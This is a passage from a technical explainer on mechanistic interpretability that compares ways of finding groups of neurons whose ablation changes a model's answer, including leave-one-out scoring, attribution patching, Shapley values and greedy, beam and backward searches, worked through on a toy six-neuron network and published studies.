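Patching twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. After the selected neurons were patched, the models' written answers began with the bridge on 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. This count is generous in at least one case. When asked for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "Liverpool, England", giving the bridge and then the right answer.

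These neurons are sensitive to the particular question, unlike those in the capitals experiment. Patching lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1, pushing the models away from "Scar" and towards "Simba". But patching in values from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin at the median. Much of the damage therefore doesn't require the matching bridge, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

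The full group of twelve was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest flipping subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. A single neuron was enough for 8 of the 28 questions that the full groups flipped. Similarly, in a comment under the exploratory forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, its author writes that about five neurons in late layers were sometimes enough to flip Gemma-2-2B's decision.

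If two disjoint groups of neurons were backups for each other, patching either one alone would leave the answer intact. Here, patching either one flips the answer, so finding two such groups is not evidence of redundancy. A simpler explanation is that many neurons contribute to the right answer's lead over the bridge, and a group flips the answer if its contribution is larger than that lead. When the lead is small, several disjoint groups can each contribute enough to flip the answer.

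The results fit this explanation. Of the flipped questions, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had disjoint alternatives, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this is a pattern to test again rather than a finding. The counts are also slightly fragile. Qwen3-1.7B would have had disjoint alternatives on four questions instead of three if exact ties had counted as flips. Yavuz also identified the disjoint groups from margins, without checking what the model would write.

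### Adding up, inside the pool

The slopes of about 0.8 mean that removing a group does less damage than the sum of its members' single effects. Overlap like that between A and B produces this result. In the six-neuron network, the slope across all subsets of {A, B, E} is 0.78, even though A and B are the only pair that interacts.

Yavuz found few interacting pairs, but the test could detect only large interactions. The second study used a number format with coarse rounding, which produced noise of up to 0.5 logits. The threshold was three times the noise, so an interaction in the noisiest model had to exceed 1.5 logits to count. The whole margin on some questions might be smaller than that. Many smaller overlaps could therefore lower the slope without being counted as interacting pairs.

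Because effects in such a pool are nearly additive, with an R² between 0.84 and 0.90, sorting the neurons by their single effects takes little compute and should usually come close to the best group, but may not identify it. Yavuz has published the saved results, so other researchers can run any search on them and compare the group it returns with the best one.

Near-additivity inside a pool is much weaker evidence about the rest of the network. Suppose a researcher chooses three of the six neurons by their single effects. The pool is then A, B and E, and the most damaging of its eight subsets has an effect of 6. The search is exact within this pool but misses {C, D}, which has an effect of 10. It would still miss that pair if the researcher added C without D.

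Yavuz's pools have a similar bias. The six neurons chosen by measured effect all matter on their own. Yavuz chose the other six using a gradient estimate, which also reflects a small change to one neuron while its possible backups keep working. Yavuz acknowledges that these criteria favour neurons that matter individually and "may miss purely synergistic ones", meaning neurons that matter only in combination. The low number of interactions may therefore partly reflect how Yavuz chose the neurons.

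Other evidence suggests that additivity is not a general rule. Shilov and colleagues found six "an" neurons that compensate for one another when most other neurons are removed. They measured this with KL divergence, which can make additive changes in logits look like interactions, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. They also chose neurons differently, by searching for ones that recur together instead of ranking them by their individual effects.

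Choosing pools at random would avoid the bias against backup pairs, but a random pool would almost never contain one. BERT-base has 9,984 neurons, so a random pool of twelve has about one chance in 755,000 of containing both members of a given pair. Testing every possible pool is impractical because there are about 2 × 10³⁹ of them, so finding the right pool is as hard as finding the group itself.

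A larger pool would be more likely to contain both members of a pair, but the number of subsets doubles with each neuron added. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. A group of that size has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to test.

### Networks small enough to test completely

The choice of pool doesn't matter if the pool is the whole network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for the pool to include every neuron. They wanted to know whether a network's behaviour has a single correct explanation, as researchers often assume when they write about "the" circuit for a task.

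Their main example is a multilayer perceptron with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. They listed every possible circuit, meaning every selection of neurons and connections that links inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest of the network removed to check whether it worked alone. Yavuz instead removes a group of neurons and looks for damage in what remains.

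Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. A circuit's neurons can be read as logic gates, such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". The average circuit had 535.8 such readings that matched its neurons' activations, so there were 45,543 explanations in total for a network with six hidden neurons.

There is somewhat less ambiguity about which neurons matter than the count of 85 circuits suggests. Every working circuit needs at least one neuron from each hidden layer, so only 7 × 7 = 49 groups of hidden neurons are possible, and some of the circuits must contain the same neurons and differ only in their connections. Many may also include unnecessary parts, because the count is not limited to minimal circuits. In the six-neuron network, 18 groups are sufficient to keep the damage below 4, but only four of them have no unnecessary neurons.

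As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found in this way rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These figures are lower bounds because the number of combinations soon became too large to test them all. A network with five neurons per hidden layer has 40 connections and about 1.1 × 10¹² ways to choose among them, so the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

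Training networks of fixed size on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations per gate, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models have far more to do than compute XOR, but they also have far more neurons, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Two of its hidden layers have 128 neurons each, too many to search completely. They therefore searched only the narrow layers at the end, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 working circuits. Each of these can be joined to any working circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole classifier has at least 3,209.

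So eliminating search error doesn't guarantee a single answer. If two searches return different groups, one search may have failed, or both groups may be valid. Preferring the smallest group doesn't always leave only one. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity was not enough to identify a single explanation in their experiments, and they question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely because it needs one more neuron.

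How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that any working circuit may be enough for predicting or controlling the network. They suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want to know how the network produces its answer, including a causal justification for leaving a component out. In the six-neuron network, {A, B, C} would fail such a test because it leaves out D, the backup for C.

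## Scoring neurons one at a time: leave-one-out

When a pool of neurons is too large to test in full, leave-one-out scoring is the search that takes the least compute, because it needs only one ablation per neuron. Sajjad and colleagues' survey illustrates it with prediction difference analysis, which *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) uses to explain why an image classifier chose a particular label.

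### Removing pieces of an image

Prediction difference analysis scores a feature *i* of an image *x* by its weight of evidence for a class *c*:

WEᵢ(*c* | *x*) = log₂ odds(*c* | *x*) − log₂ odds(*c* | *x* without *i*).

The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the class. If removing a feature lowers the probability of "cockatoo" from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1, so the feature has a weight of 3.2 bits. A negative weight means that the classifier gives the class a higher probability without the feature.

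The classifier needs a value for every pixel, so Zintgraf and colleagues replace the removed pixels with ten plausible sets of values and average the resulting probabilities. An earlier version of the method drew these values independently of the rest of the picture. Their version uses conditional sampling, which draws them from a distribution that depends on the surrounding pixels. A patch of clear sky is then replaced with more clear sky, so its weight is close to zero. A feature scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours.

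Conditional sampling is a sensible way to explain a picture, but it would hinder a search for backup neurons. If two neurons carry the same signal, each is easy to predict from the other, so conditional sampling would restore the lost signal and both would score close to zero.

Zintgraf and colleagues expected a classifier to be robust to the loss of a single pixel, so they removed square patches instead. The patches overlap, and each pixel's score is its average over all the patches that contain it. Removing single pixels did have a measurable effect, but the signs of the scores were hard to interpret. Very large patches gave blurred results, and patches of 10 × 10 pixels were a good compromise. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 46,225 such patches, so ten samples for each require about 462,000 runs of the classifier. One image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the classifier.

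A square patch is already a group of pixels, and it is a reasonable guess at which pixels belong together. The order of neurons in an MLP layer is arbitrary, so neurons 12 and 13 may be unrelated, and we can't use position to decide which neurons to group.

The equations extend to hidden units, where one can replace a unit's activation with sampled values and measure the average change in a unit of a later layer. But the reported experiments remove only image patches, even when they measure how a hidden layer responds.

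### From pixels to neurons

In the simpler neuron version, a researcher ablates each neuron alone, sorts the neurons by effect and takes the top *k*. As shown earlier, the top two in the six-neuron network are {A, B} instead of {C, D}.

This result has two separate causes. Adding the scores counts the shared effect of A and B twice, which gives 7 instead of 4. The backup pair, C and D, also ranks low because each neuron scores zero alone, even though removing both does 10 damage. When effects are nearly additive, as in Yavuz's pools of twelve, neither problem matters much.

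Pruning can deal with the first. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) knocks out each attention head alone and ranks the heads by the resulting probability of a target class. It adds heads to a group from the top of the ranking until that probability exceeds 0.5, then prunes the group. Pruning {A, B} in a similar way would leave A, which does 4 damage by itself. But pruning only removes neurons, so it can't add C and D.

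The second failure affects prediction difference analysis too. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, give the example of a classifier that outputs the largest of three inputs. For the inputs 1, 1 and 0, removing any one leaves the output at 1, so all three score zero, although the first two support the decision.

Gu and Tresp looked for the same pattern in five image classifiers, using a photograph of two zebras. Removing a zebra's head or part of its body hardly changed the probability of "zebra", and the largest drop was from 0.9805 to 0.9711. The changes may look small partly because they are measured as differences in probability. One classifier's probability fell by only 0.0004, from 0.9999 to 0.9995, but that is 2.3 bits of evidence in the formula above. Gu and Tresp also compared logits, and the pattern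 remained in some of the classifiers.

Their remedy is to keep one patch and remove everything else. In the six-neuron network, removing all the neurons does 16 damage. Removing all but C does only 6, so keeping C prevents 10, and so does keeping D. Keeping A prevents only 1, because B is still removed, and removing B alone does 3. This test finds the backup pair, C and D, with one ablation per neuron. It works less well when an answer depends on several neurons at once, because keeping only one of them preserves nothing. Gu and Tresp can enlarge a patch of zebra stripes to fill the image, but there is no equivalent operation for a single neuron.

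### When later layers compensate

Backup pairs matter in practice because later layers of a language model often make up for part of what an ablation removes, an effect researchers call self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which the model computes its answer. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit. One would expect ablating a layer to cost at least that much, since later layers also lose their input from it. In most layers it cost less. The change in the logit is roughly

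−(direct effect) + (self-repair).

McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a layer that adds 1 to the logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance.

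The compensation came from two sources. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less when the support for that answer was gone.

Self-repair removes a larger share of some scores than others, which can change the ranking. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate, so leave-one-out can rank a late component above an earlier one that contributes more. McGrath and colleagues suggest that important components are more likely to withstand ablation, but they ablated whole layers, so their percentages don't carry over to single neurons.

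The best-documented backups are attention heads in GPT-2 small. In Li and Janson's task of choosing between two names, three heads contribute much of the signal for the right one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the model's margin for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single effects. When they removed the three heads and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups had made up for part of the loss.

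Gong and colleagues tested whether various scores could pick out the eight backups among 141 heads. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5, and single ablation reached only 0.603. They also prove that no score based only on activation, gradient and single effect can always distinguish backups from irrelevant components, because a completely dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on all three.

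The paper's own method measures each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. Its AUC was 0.941. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the backup heads emerge only when the heads they back up are removed.

To use the method, a researcher has to know which components to remove first. In the six-neuron network, D's effect rises from 0 to 10 after C is removed, but stays at 0 after A is removed. A researcher following the leave-one-out ranking would remove A first, and trying every neuron as the starting point amounts to testing every pair. The evidence is also weaker beyond this well-studied circuit. In 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

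### Backups or counterweights

Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) as the most systematic earlier study, and reports that it found self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is a single explanation, which is that the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the removed component in the intact model, and the ablation merely releases that opposition.

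They asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then changed the core's signal in steps, from its normal value through a neutral midpoint to the value it takes on the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the verdict.

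For 68 of the 81 components, support changed reliably and roughly linearly with the core's signal. As the signal weakened, 52 of them gave more support or less opposition, and Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. The other 16 weakened along with the core. They found no component whose support stayed flat and then jumped, as it would if the component switched on only when the core failed. The proportions may not hold for other components, because they chose these 81 for their links to words such as "true" and "false". They also tested the four models on only this one task.

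A dormant backup scores zero in leave-one-out. A counterweight that opposes the right answer has a negative score, because the network does better without it. If removing the core weakens that opposition but doesn't eliminate it, the core and the counterweight have a positive interaction, yet adding the counterweight to the removed group still reduces the damage. A positive interaction is therefore not enough reason for a search to include a neuron.

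The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The eight backups in GPT-2 small together contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so they were not all dormant. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads on the same names task, and seven followed the straight-line pattern, all as counterweights. Their definition includes heads that help a little in the intact model and more as the signal weakens.

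Components often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backups. Training can also change self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the names task increased it for one attention head, so a ranking made before fine-tuning may be wrong afterwards.

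### Estimating the scores from gradients

Even ablating each neuron once can take too long. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, with each neuron counted separately at each token position. At 1,000 ablations a second, testing them all on that one prompt would take a month.

Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all these effects at once. It needs two inputs: a clean prompt, such as one that asks for Barcelona's country, and a second prompt with a different answer, such as one about Beijing. If *a* is a neuron's activation on the clean prompt, *a*′ its activation on the other prompt and *L* the model's loss on the right answer, the estimated effect of replacing *a* with *a*′ is

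(*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*L*/∂*a*.

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*a* is the rate at which the loss changes for a small change in the activation. Two forward runs provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every neuron. Kramár and colleagues then ablate the neurons with the largest estimates one by one to check those estimates. This removes false positives but misses neurons whose estimates are wrongly small.

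They found two common causes of such false negatives, one of which is saturation. When an attention head gives almost all its weight to one word, a small change to its input makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change could redirect the head completely. The corrected method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

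The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the loss by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, ten times too small. To break up the cancellation, AtP* recomputes the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averages the sizes of the results. This requires one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, the correction greatly improved the ranking of the worst-missed neurons.

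In these experiments, AtP found the components with the largest single effects using much less compute than the alternatives, and AtP* improved on it. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts, but they recommend plain AtP for neurons when averaging over many prompts, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt.

Both versions estimate the single effect, so neither is designed to find backups. C's single effect is zero, so an estimate of zero is correct. Zeroing the gradient through a layer removes some compensation from the estimate, but in Gong and colleagues' test it raised AtP's AUC for the backup heads only slightly, from 0.650 to 0.665.

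Kramár and colleagues also test whether the ranking missed any neurons with large effects. They set aside the neurons with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024, and ablate random subsets of the rest. For each remaining neuron, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. A statistical test gives an upper bound on the largest single effect among these neurons, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. In one of their examples, the bound levelled off fairly early at the largest effect that AtP* had missed. In another, where AtP* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as they added more samples.

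The bound covers only the effect of removing each neuron alone. C and D could both pass a perfect version of this test, and removing them together could still do 10 damage.

### Averaging over random groups

Researchers can also compute the score itself from random groups. If they remove each neuron with probability *p*, C's score is the average damage from removing groups that include C minus the average damage from removing groups that don't. In the six-neuron network, removing C adds 10 to the damage when D is also removed and nothing otherwise, so C's score is 10*p*. Removing A adds 4 when B is present and 1 when B is also removed, so A's score is 4 − 3*p*.

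Kramár and colleagues include this method in their comparison as Subsampling. They want to estimate single effects, so they treat the part that depends on *p* as a bias. In a search for backup pairs, that part is the useful signal.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, uses a related average called the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. A neuron's Shapley value is the damage its removal adds, averaged over every possible order of removing the neurons one by one. C is removed after D in half of the orders, so its value is 5. A adds 4 when removed before B and 1 when removed after B, so its value is 2.5.

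| Score | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed alone | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removed after all the others | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Random groups, *p* = 0.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Random groups, *p* = 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 16, the damage from removing everything, and are highest for C and D. They match the scores for *p* = 0.5 because this network has only pairwise interactions. With *p* = 0.1, C and D still rank below A, B and E, so whether the method finds the pair can depend on the share of neurons removed.

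Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the effect of removing every subset of neurons, so Ghorbani and Zou instead remove neurons in randomly sampled orders. In BERT-base, one complete order takes 9,984 ablations, so a thousand orders would take almost three hours on a single input at 1,000 ablations a second. They save time by stopping an order once the network's performance has collapsed, and by concentrating further samples on the neurons that might still belong at the top of the ranking. They applied the method to the convolutional filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, and removing the 30 highest-ranked filters destroyed most of its accuracy. This shows that the ranking finds a very damaging group, but it doesn't rule out a more damaging group of 30.

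Harshay Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry describe COAR (component attribution via regression) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). They ablate many random groups of components and fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which components were removed. Each component's coefficient is its score. When every neuron has the same independent chance of removal, these coefficients approach the random-group scores in the table as the number of ablations grows. An ordinary regression needs at least as many ablations as it has coefficients, so BERT-base would require about 10,000. The researchers also use the scores to edit models, for example to make a classifier forget a class.

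A further difficulty is that large networks may stop working long before half of their neurons are removed. Suppose a network fails completely once a random tenth of its neurons is missing. C and D then add their joint damage only in the 1% of removal orders that place both in the first tenth. C's Shapley value drops from 5 to about 0.05, while A's drops only to about 0.4, so the average again favours A, the neuron that matters alone.

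Removing fewer neurons keeps the network working but makes the pair harder to detect. With *p* = 0.01, C and D are missing together in one group out of 10,000, so seeing this a hundred times takes about a million ablations. C's score would be 0.1, and the researcher would have to distinguish it from F's score of 0 while about a hundred other neurons in BERT-base are missing from each group.

### One score per neuron is not enough

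Even perfect scores would not always give the best group, because the top two neurons in any ranking include the top one. In the six-neuron network, A is the best single neuron but isn't in the best pair, so no ranking can give both. The Shapley ranking gives the best pair, C and D, but it also picks one of them as the best single neuron, and removing either one alone has no effect.

Ranking can also fail when the group size is fixed. Suppose the network has a second backup pair, G and H, which also does 10 damage when both are missing. Removing C or G alone now does 0.2 damage, while removing D or H alone still does none. The Shapley values are 5.1 for C and G and 4.9 for D and H. Removing the top two, C and G, does only 0.4 damage, while removing either backup pair does 10. The scores are correct, but they don't show which neurons back each other up.

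The party network from the hardness proof has the same problem on a larger scale. If the pool contains only the brakes and the output measure counts the pairs of acquaintances whose switches are on, each brake's Shapley value is half the number of people that guest knows. These values are easy to compute, but finding *k* guests who all know one another is still NP-hard, and the *k* guests whose brakes have the highest values may not know one another.

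## Building the group step by step: greedy and beam search

Removing one neuron may do damage only if another is removed too, which scoring neurons individually can't show. Greedy and beam search rescore the remaining candidates after each choice by ablating each one together with the neurons already in the group.

### Greedy search

To look for a damaging group of *k* neurons, a greedy search takes these steps:

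1. Start with an empty group.
2. Ablate the group together with each neuron outside it, one at a time, and record the effects.
3. Add the neuron that gives the largest effect.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group has *k* members.

Choosing a group of *k* neurons from a pool of *n* takes *n* ablations in the first round, *n* − 1 in the second, and so on, for a total of *kn* − *k*(*k* − 1)/2. For a group of ten in BERT-base, this is 99,795 ablations. At 1,000 ablations a second, they take about 100 seconds on one input, compared with ten seconds for leave-one-out.

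In the six-neuron network, as shown earlier, a greedy search for two neurons returns {A, E} and misses {C, D}. Its result is still better than {A, B}, the pair with the largest single effects, because the second round accounts for the overlap between A and B.

With *k* = 4, the result depends on how the search breaks a tie. The best group is {A, C, D, E}, with an effect of 16. Once the search has picked A and E, none of the other four neurons adds any damage on its own, so the third choice is a tie. A search that breaks ties at random picks C or D half of the time, then adds the other in the fourth round, which raises the effect by 10. Otherwise it finishes with an effect of 6. Stopping as soon as no neuron adds damage would save time, but the search would never reach C and D.

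### Beam search

A beam search keeps the best *b* partial groups instead of one:

1. Ablate each neuron alone and keep the *b* neurons with the largest effects.
2. Extend each of these groups by every neuron outside it, and ablate each new group.
3. Keep the *b* new groups with the largest effects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups have *k* members, then return the best one.

After the first round, a beam search of width *b* needs up to *b* times as many ablations per round as a greedy search. For a group of ten neurons in BERT-base, a beam of width 5 needs up to 459,000 ablations, which take less than eight minutes. A beam of width 100 needs about nine million, which take two and a half hours.

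The table compares the searches on the six-neuron network with *k* = 2. It includes backward elimination, which starts with every neuron removed.

| Search | Ablations | Group returned | Effect | Search error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting single effects | 6 | {A, B} | 4 | 6 |
| Greedy | 11 | {A, E} | 6 | 4 |
| Beam, width 3 | 18 | {A, E} | 6 | 4 |
| Beam, width 4 | 20 | {C, D} or {A, E} | 10 or 6 | 0 or 4 |
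| Beam, width 5 | 21 | {C, D} | 10 | 0 |
| Backward elimination | 18 | {C, D} | 10 | 0 |
| Testing every pair | 15 | {C, D} | 10 | 0 |

A beam of width 3 keeps A, B and E, so it never tests C and D together. A beam of width 4 also keeps one of C, D and F, which tie at zero. If it breaks ties at random, it finds the pair two times out of three. A beam of width 5 always finds the pair, but only because it drops a single neuron and so tests all 15 pairs.

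The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose that 984 neurons in a network the size of BERT-base do some damage when removed alone, and that the other 9,000, including C and D, do none. A beam of width 1,984 has room for 1,000 of the 9,000, so it has about a 21% chance of keeping C or D. Its second round tests 17.8 million pairs, which takes about five hours. Testing the same number of random pairs would have a 36% chance of finding {C, D}. The beam's chance is lower because many of the pairs it tests include a neuron that does damage alone.

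Widening the beam is still a useful check on a greedy search. If a wider beam finds a group with an effect of 9 where the greedy search found 6, the greedy result is at least 3 below the best possible effect. If both return the same group, that is only weak evidence that the group is the best one, because both searches may have dropped C and D in the first round. A wider beam can even return a worse group, since partial groups that look better early on can displace the one that would have led to the best result.

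### Starting with everything removed

Backward elimination starts with the whole pool ablated and restores one neuron at a time, each time choosing the one whose return reduces the damage least, until *k* neurons remain ablated.

With all six neurons removed, the damage is 16. Restoring B or F undoes none of it, so the search restores both. It then restores E, which undoes 2, and A, which undoes 4. Restoring either C or D would have undone 10, so the search leaves both removed and returns {C, D}. Searching in this direction makes a backup pair easy to find because both members are already removed.

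The search does worse if it continues to a single neuron. It has to restore either C or D, and removing only the other does no damage, whereas removing only A does 4. The same problem arises whenever a group of backups is larger than *k*. If three neurons do damage only when all three are removed, a backward search for two neurons may keep all three removed until the last step and then return two of them, whose removal has no effect.

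Backward elimination is also slow when the group is small and the pool is large. Getting from 9,984 neurons down to ten takes about 49.8 million ablations, or 14 hours on one input. Most of these ablations remove thousands of neurons at once. If the network's accuracy has fallen to chance, restoring any one neuron may change nothing, which leaves the search no basis for choosing among them.

A researcher may instead want a small group that preserves the answer. One way to find it is to start with the intact network and repeatedly ablate the neuron whose loss does the least damage. In the six-neuron network, where the damage must stay below 4 to preserve the answer, this removes F, either C or D, and then E, for a total damage of 2. Removing any other neuron would raise the damage to at least 5, so the search stops with {A, B, C} or {A, B, D}, both of which are among the smallest sufficient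 groups. The backup pair causes no difficulty here because once C is gone, removing D would do 10 damage, so the search keeps D.

### Questions reduced to one word

Sajjad and colleagues' survey cites a search of this last kind as its example of beam search. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from a model's input, not neurons from the model, to find the shortest input for which the model still gave the same prediction.

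They score each word by leave-one-out, meaning how much the model's confidence in its original prediction drops when that word is removed. They estimate this drop from gradients, and report that this picks the same words as removing each one in turn. The basic search removes the least important word, recomputes the scores and repeats until the next removal would change the prediction.

Recomputing the scores after each removal matters because a ranking made at the start can quickly go out of date. For one question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third, although only one supposedly unimportant word had been removed in between.

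To get even shorter inputs, Feng and colleagues added a beam of width five, having found that wider beams gave similar results. The beam narrows as the input gets shorter, and once four words are left the search is greedy. They applied it to three tasks:

- SQuAD, where a model answers a question about a paragraph. The search shortened only the question, to an average of 2.27 words.
- SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search shortened only the second sentence, to 1.50 words.
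- VQA, where a model answers a question about a picture. The search shortened the question to 2.30 words.

The search reduced the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Unlike the model, people did worse with the reduced inputs. On 200 SQuAD examples that the model had answered correctly, people's score, which measures how closely their answers match the correct ones, fell from 80.58 with the full questions to 31.72 with the reduced ones. On VQA, their accuracy fell from 76.11% to 40.60%. On SNLI, it fell from 76.40% to 27.66% when the second sentence followed from the first, but only from 55.40% to 52.66% when the correct answer was "neutral", perhaps because that is a natural guess when the input gives little information. When people chose between a reduced input and one with the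 same number of words left at random, they split almost evenly.

The search did what the researchers asked and found words that were enough for the model to make its prediction, but those words don't show a sensible reason for it. A stronger search can't fix this, because the measure doesn't reward inputs that make sense. It may also find nonsensical inputs sooner.

The beam is only one cause. In another example, the question is about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gives a different place for each of the two teams. The basic search, which removes one word at a time, drops "Broncos" first. Nobody could answer the question that remains, yet the model's confidence hardly changes.

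Feng and colleagues attribute the models' overconfidence to inputs unlike those in their training data. They trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced inputs, which barely changed accuracy on normal inputs. The search then stopped at an average of 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. This supports their explanation, although 2.87 words is still very short for a question about a picture.

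Searches for sufficient groups of neurons carry a similar risk. Replacing most of a network's neurons also puts it in an unusual state, and a search that tries thousands of groups may find one that preserves the answer for reasons that have little to do with how the intact network works. Testing on new inputs will rule out groups that worked by chance, but not groups that depend on a consistent quirk of the damaged network.

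### Greedy search in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, compared greedy search with sorting as ways to find the components responsible for gender bias in a language model. After "The nurse said that", a model might give "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is about 13.1. They ran the model on the first prompt but gave selected components the activations they have on the second. The effect of a group is the proportional change in the ratio, so doubling the ratio counts as an effect of 1.

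They ran the comparison on attention heads, using sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and changing ten of them was enough to match the effect of changing them all. The first six heads greedy search chose were in layers 4 and 5. Greedy search needs 1,395 ablations per sentence to choose ten heads, while sorting needs 144.

Sorting should do nearly as well here if the heads act almost independently, and the evidence suggests they do. In five versions of GPT-2, the sum of the heads' single effects differed from the effect of changing them all at once by between 0.7% and 11.3%. Particular heads could still interact strongly, since positive and negative interactions could cancel out.

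Many heads also reduced the effect when added to the group, so the measure fails both conditions for the 63% guarantee on greedy search, as Vig and colleagues acknowledge. A randomized version of greedy search has a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the effect to keep growing, but it still requires submodularity. Vig and colleagues chose the ordinary version because its results are easier to interpret.

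Vig and colleagues didn't use greedy search on neurons because it would have taken too much computation. Instead, they sorted the neurons by their individual effects and added them 96 at a time. Their neurons are coordinates of the layers' output vectors at the profession word's position. GPT-2 small has 9,984 of them, counted as for BERT-base, and changing about 4% was enough to match the effect of changing them all. Choosing 400 neurons greedily would take 3.9 million ablations per prompt. For the dataset's 2,873 prompts, that is about 130 days at 1,000 ablations a second.

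That choice looks risky given another of their results. In GPT-2 small, the effects of changing each neuron alone add up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons combine synergistically. If so, a neuron's effect on its own would be a poor guide to whether it belongs in the group.

But much of the gap may come from the measure. Suppose 1,000 neurons each raise the ratio of "he" to "she" by 0.4%, whatever the others do. Their individual effects add up to 4.0, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.004¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 54, for an effect of 53. If we measure the difference between the two logits instead, the neurons' effects simply add up, with no interaction. Averaging over prompts can widen the gap further, because a few prompts with very large ratios dominate the average. The figures therefore don't show that GPT-2 small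 contains many groups like C and D.

### One neuron in each layer

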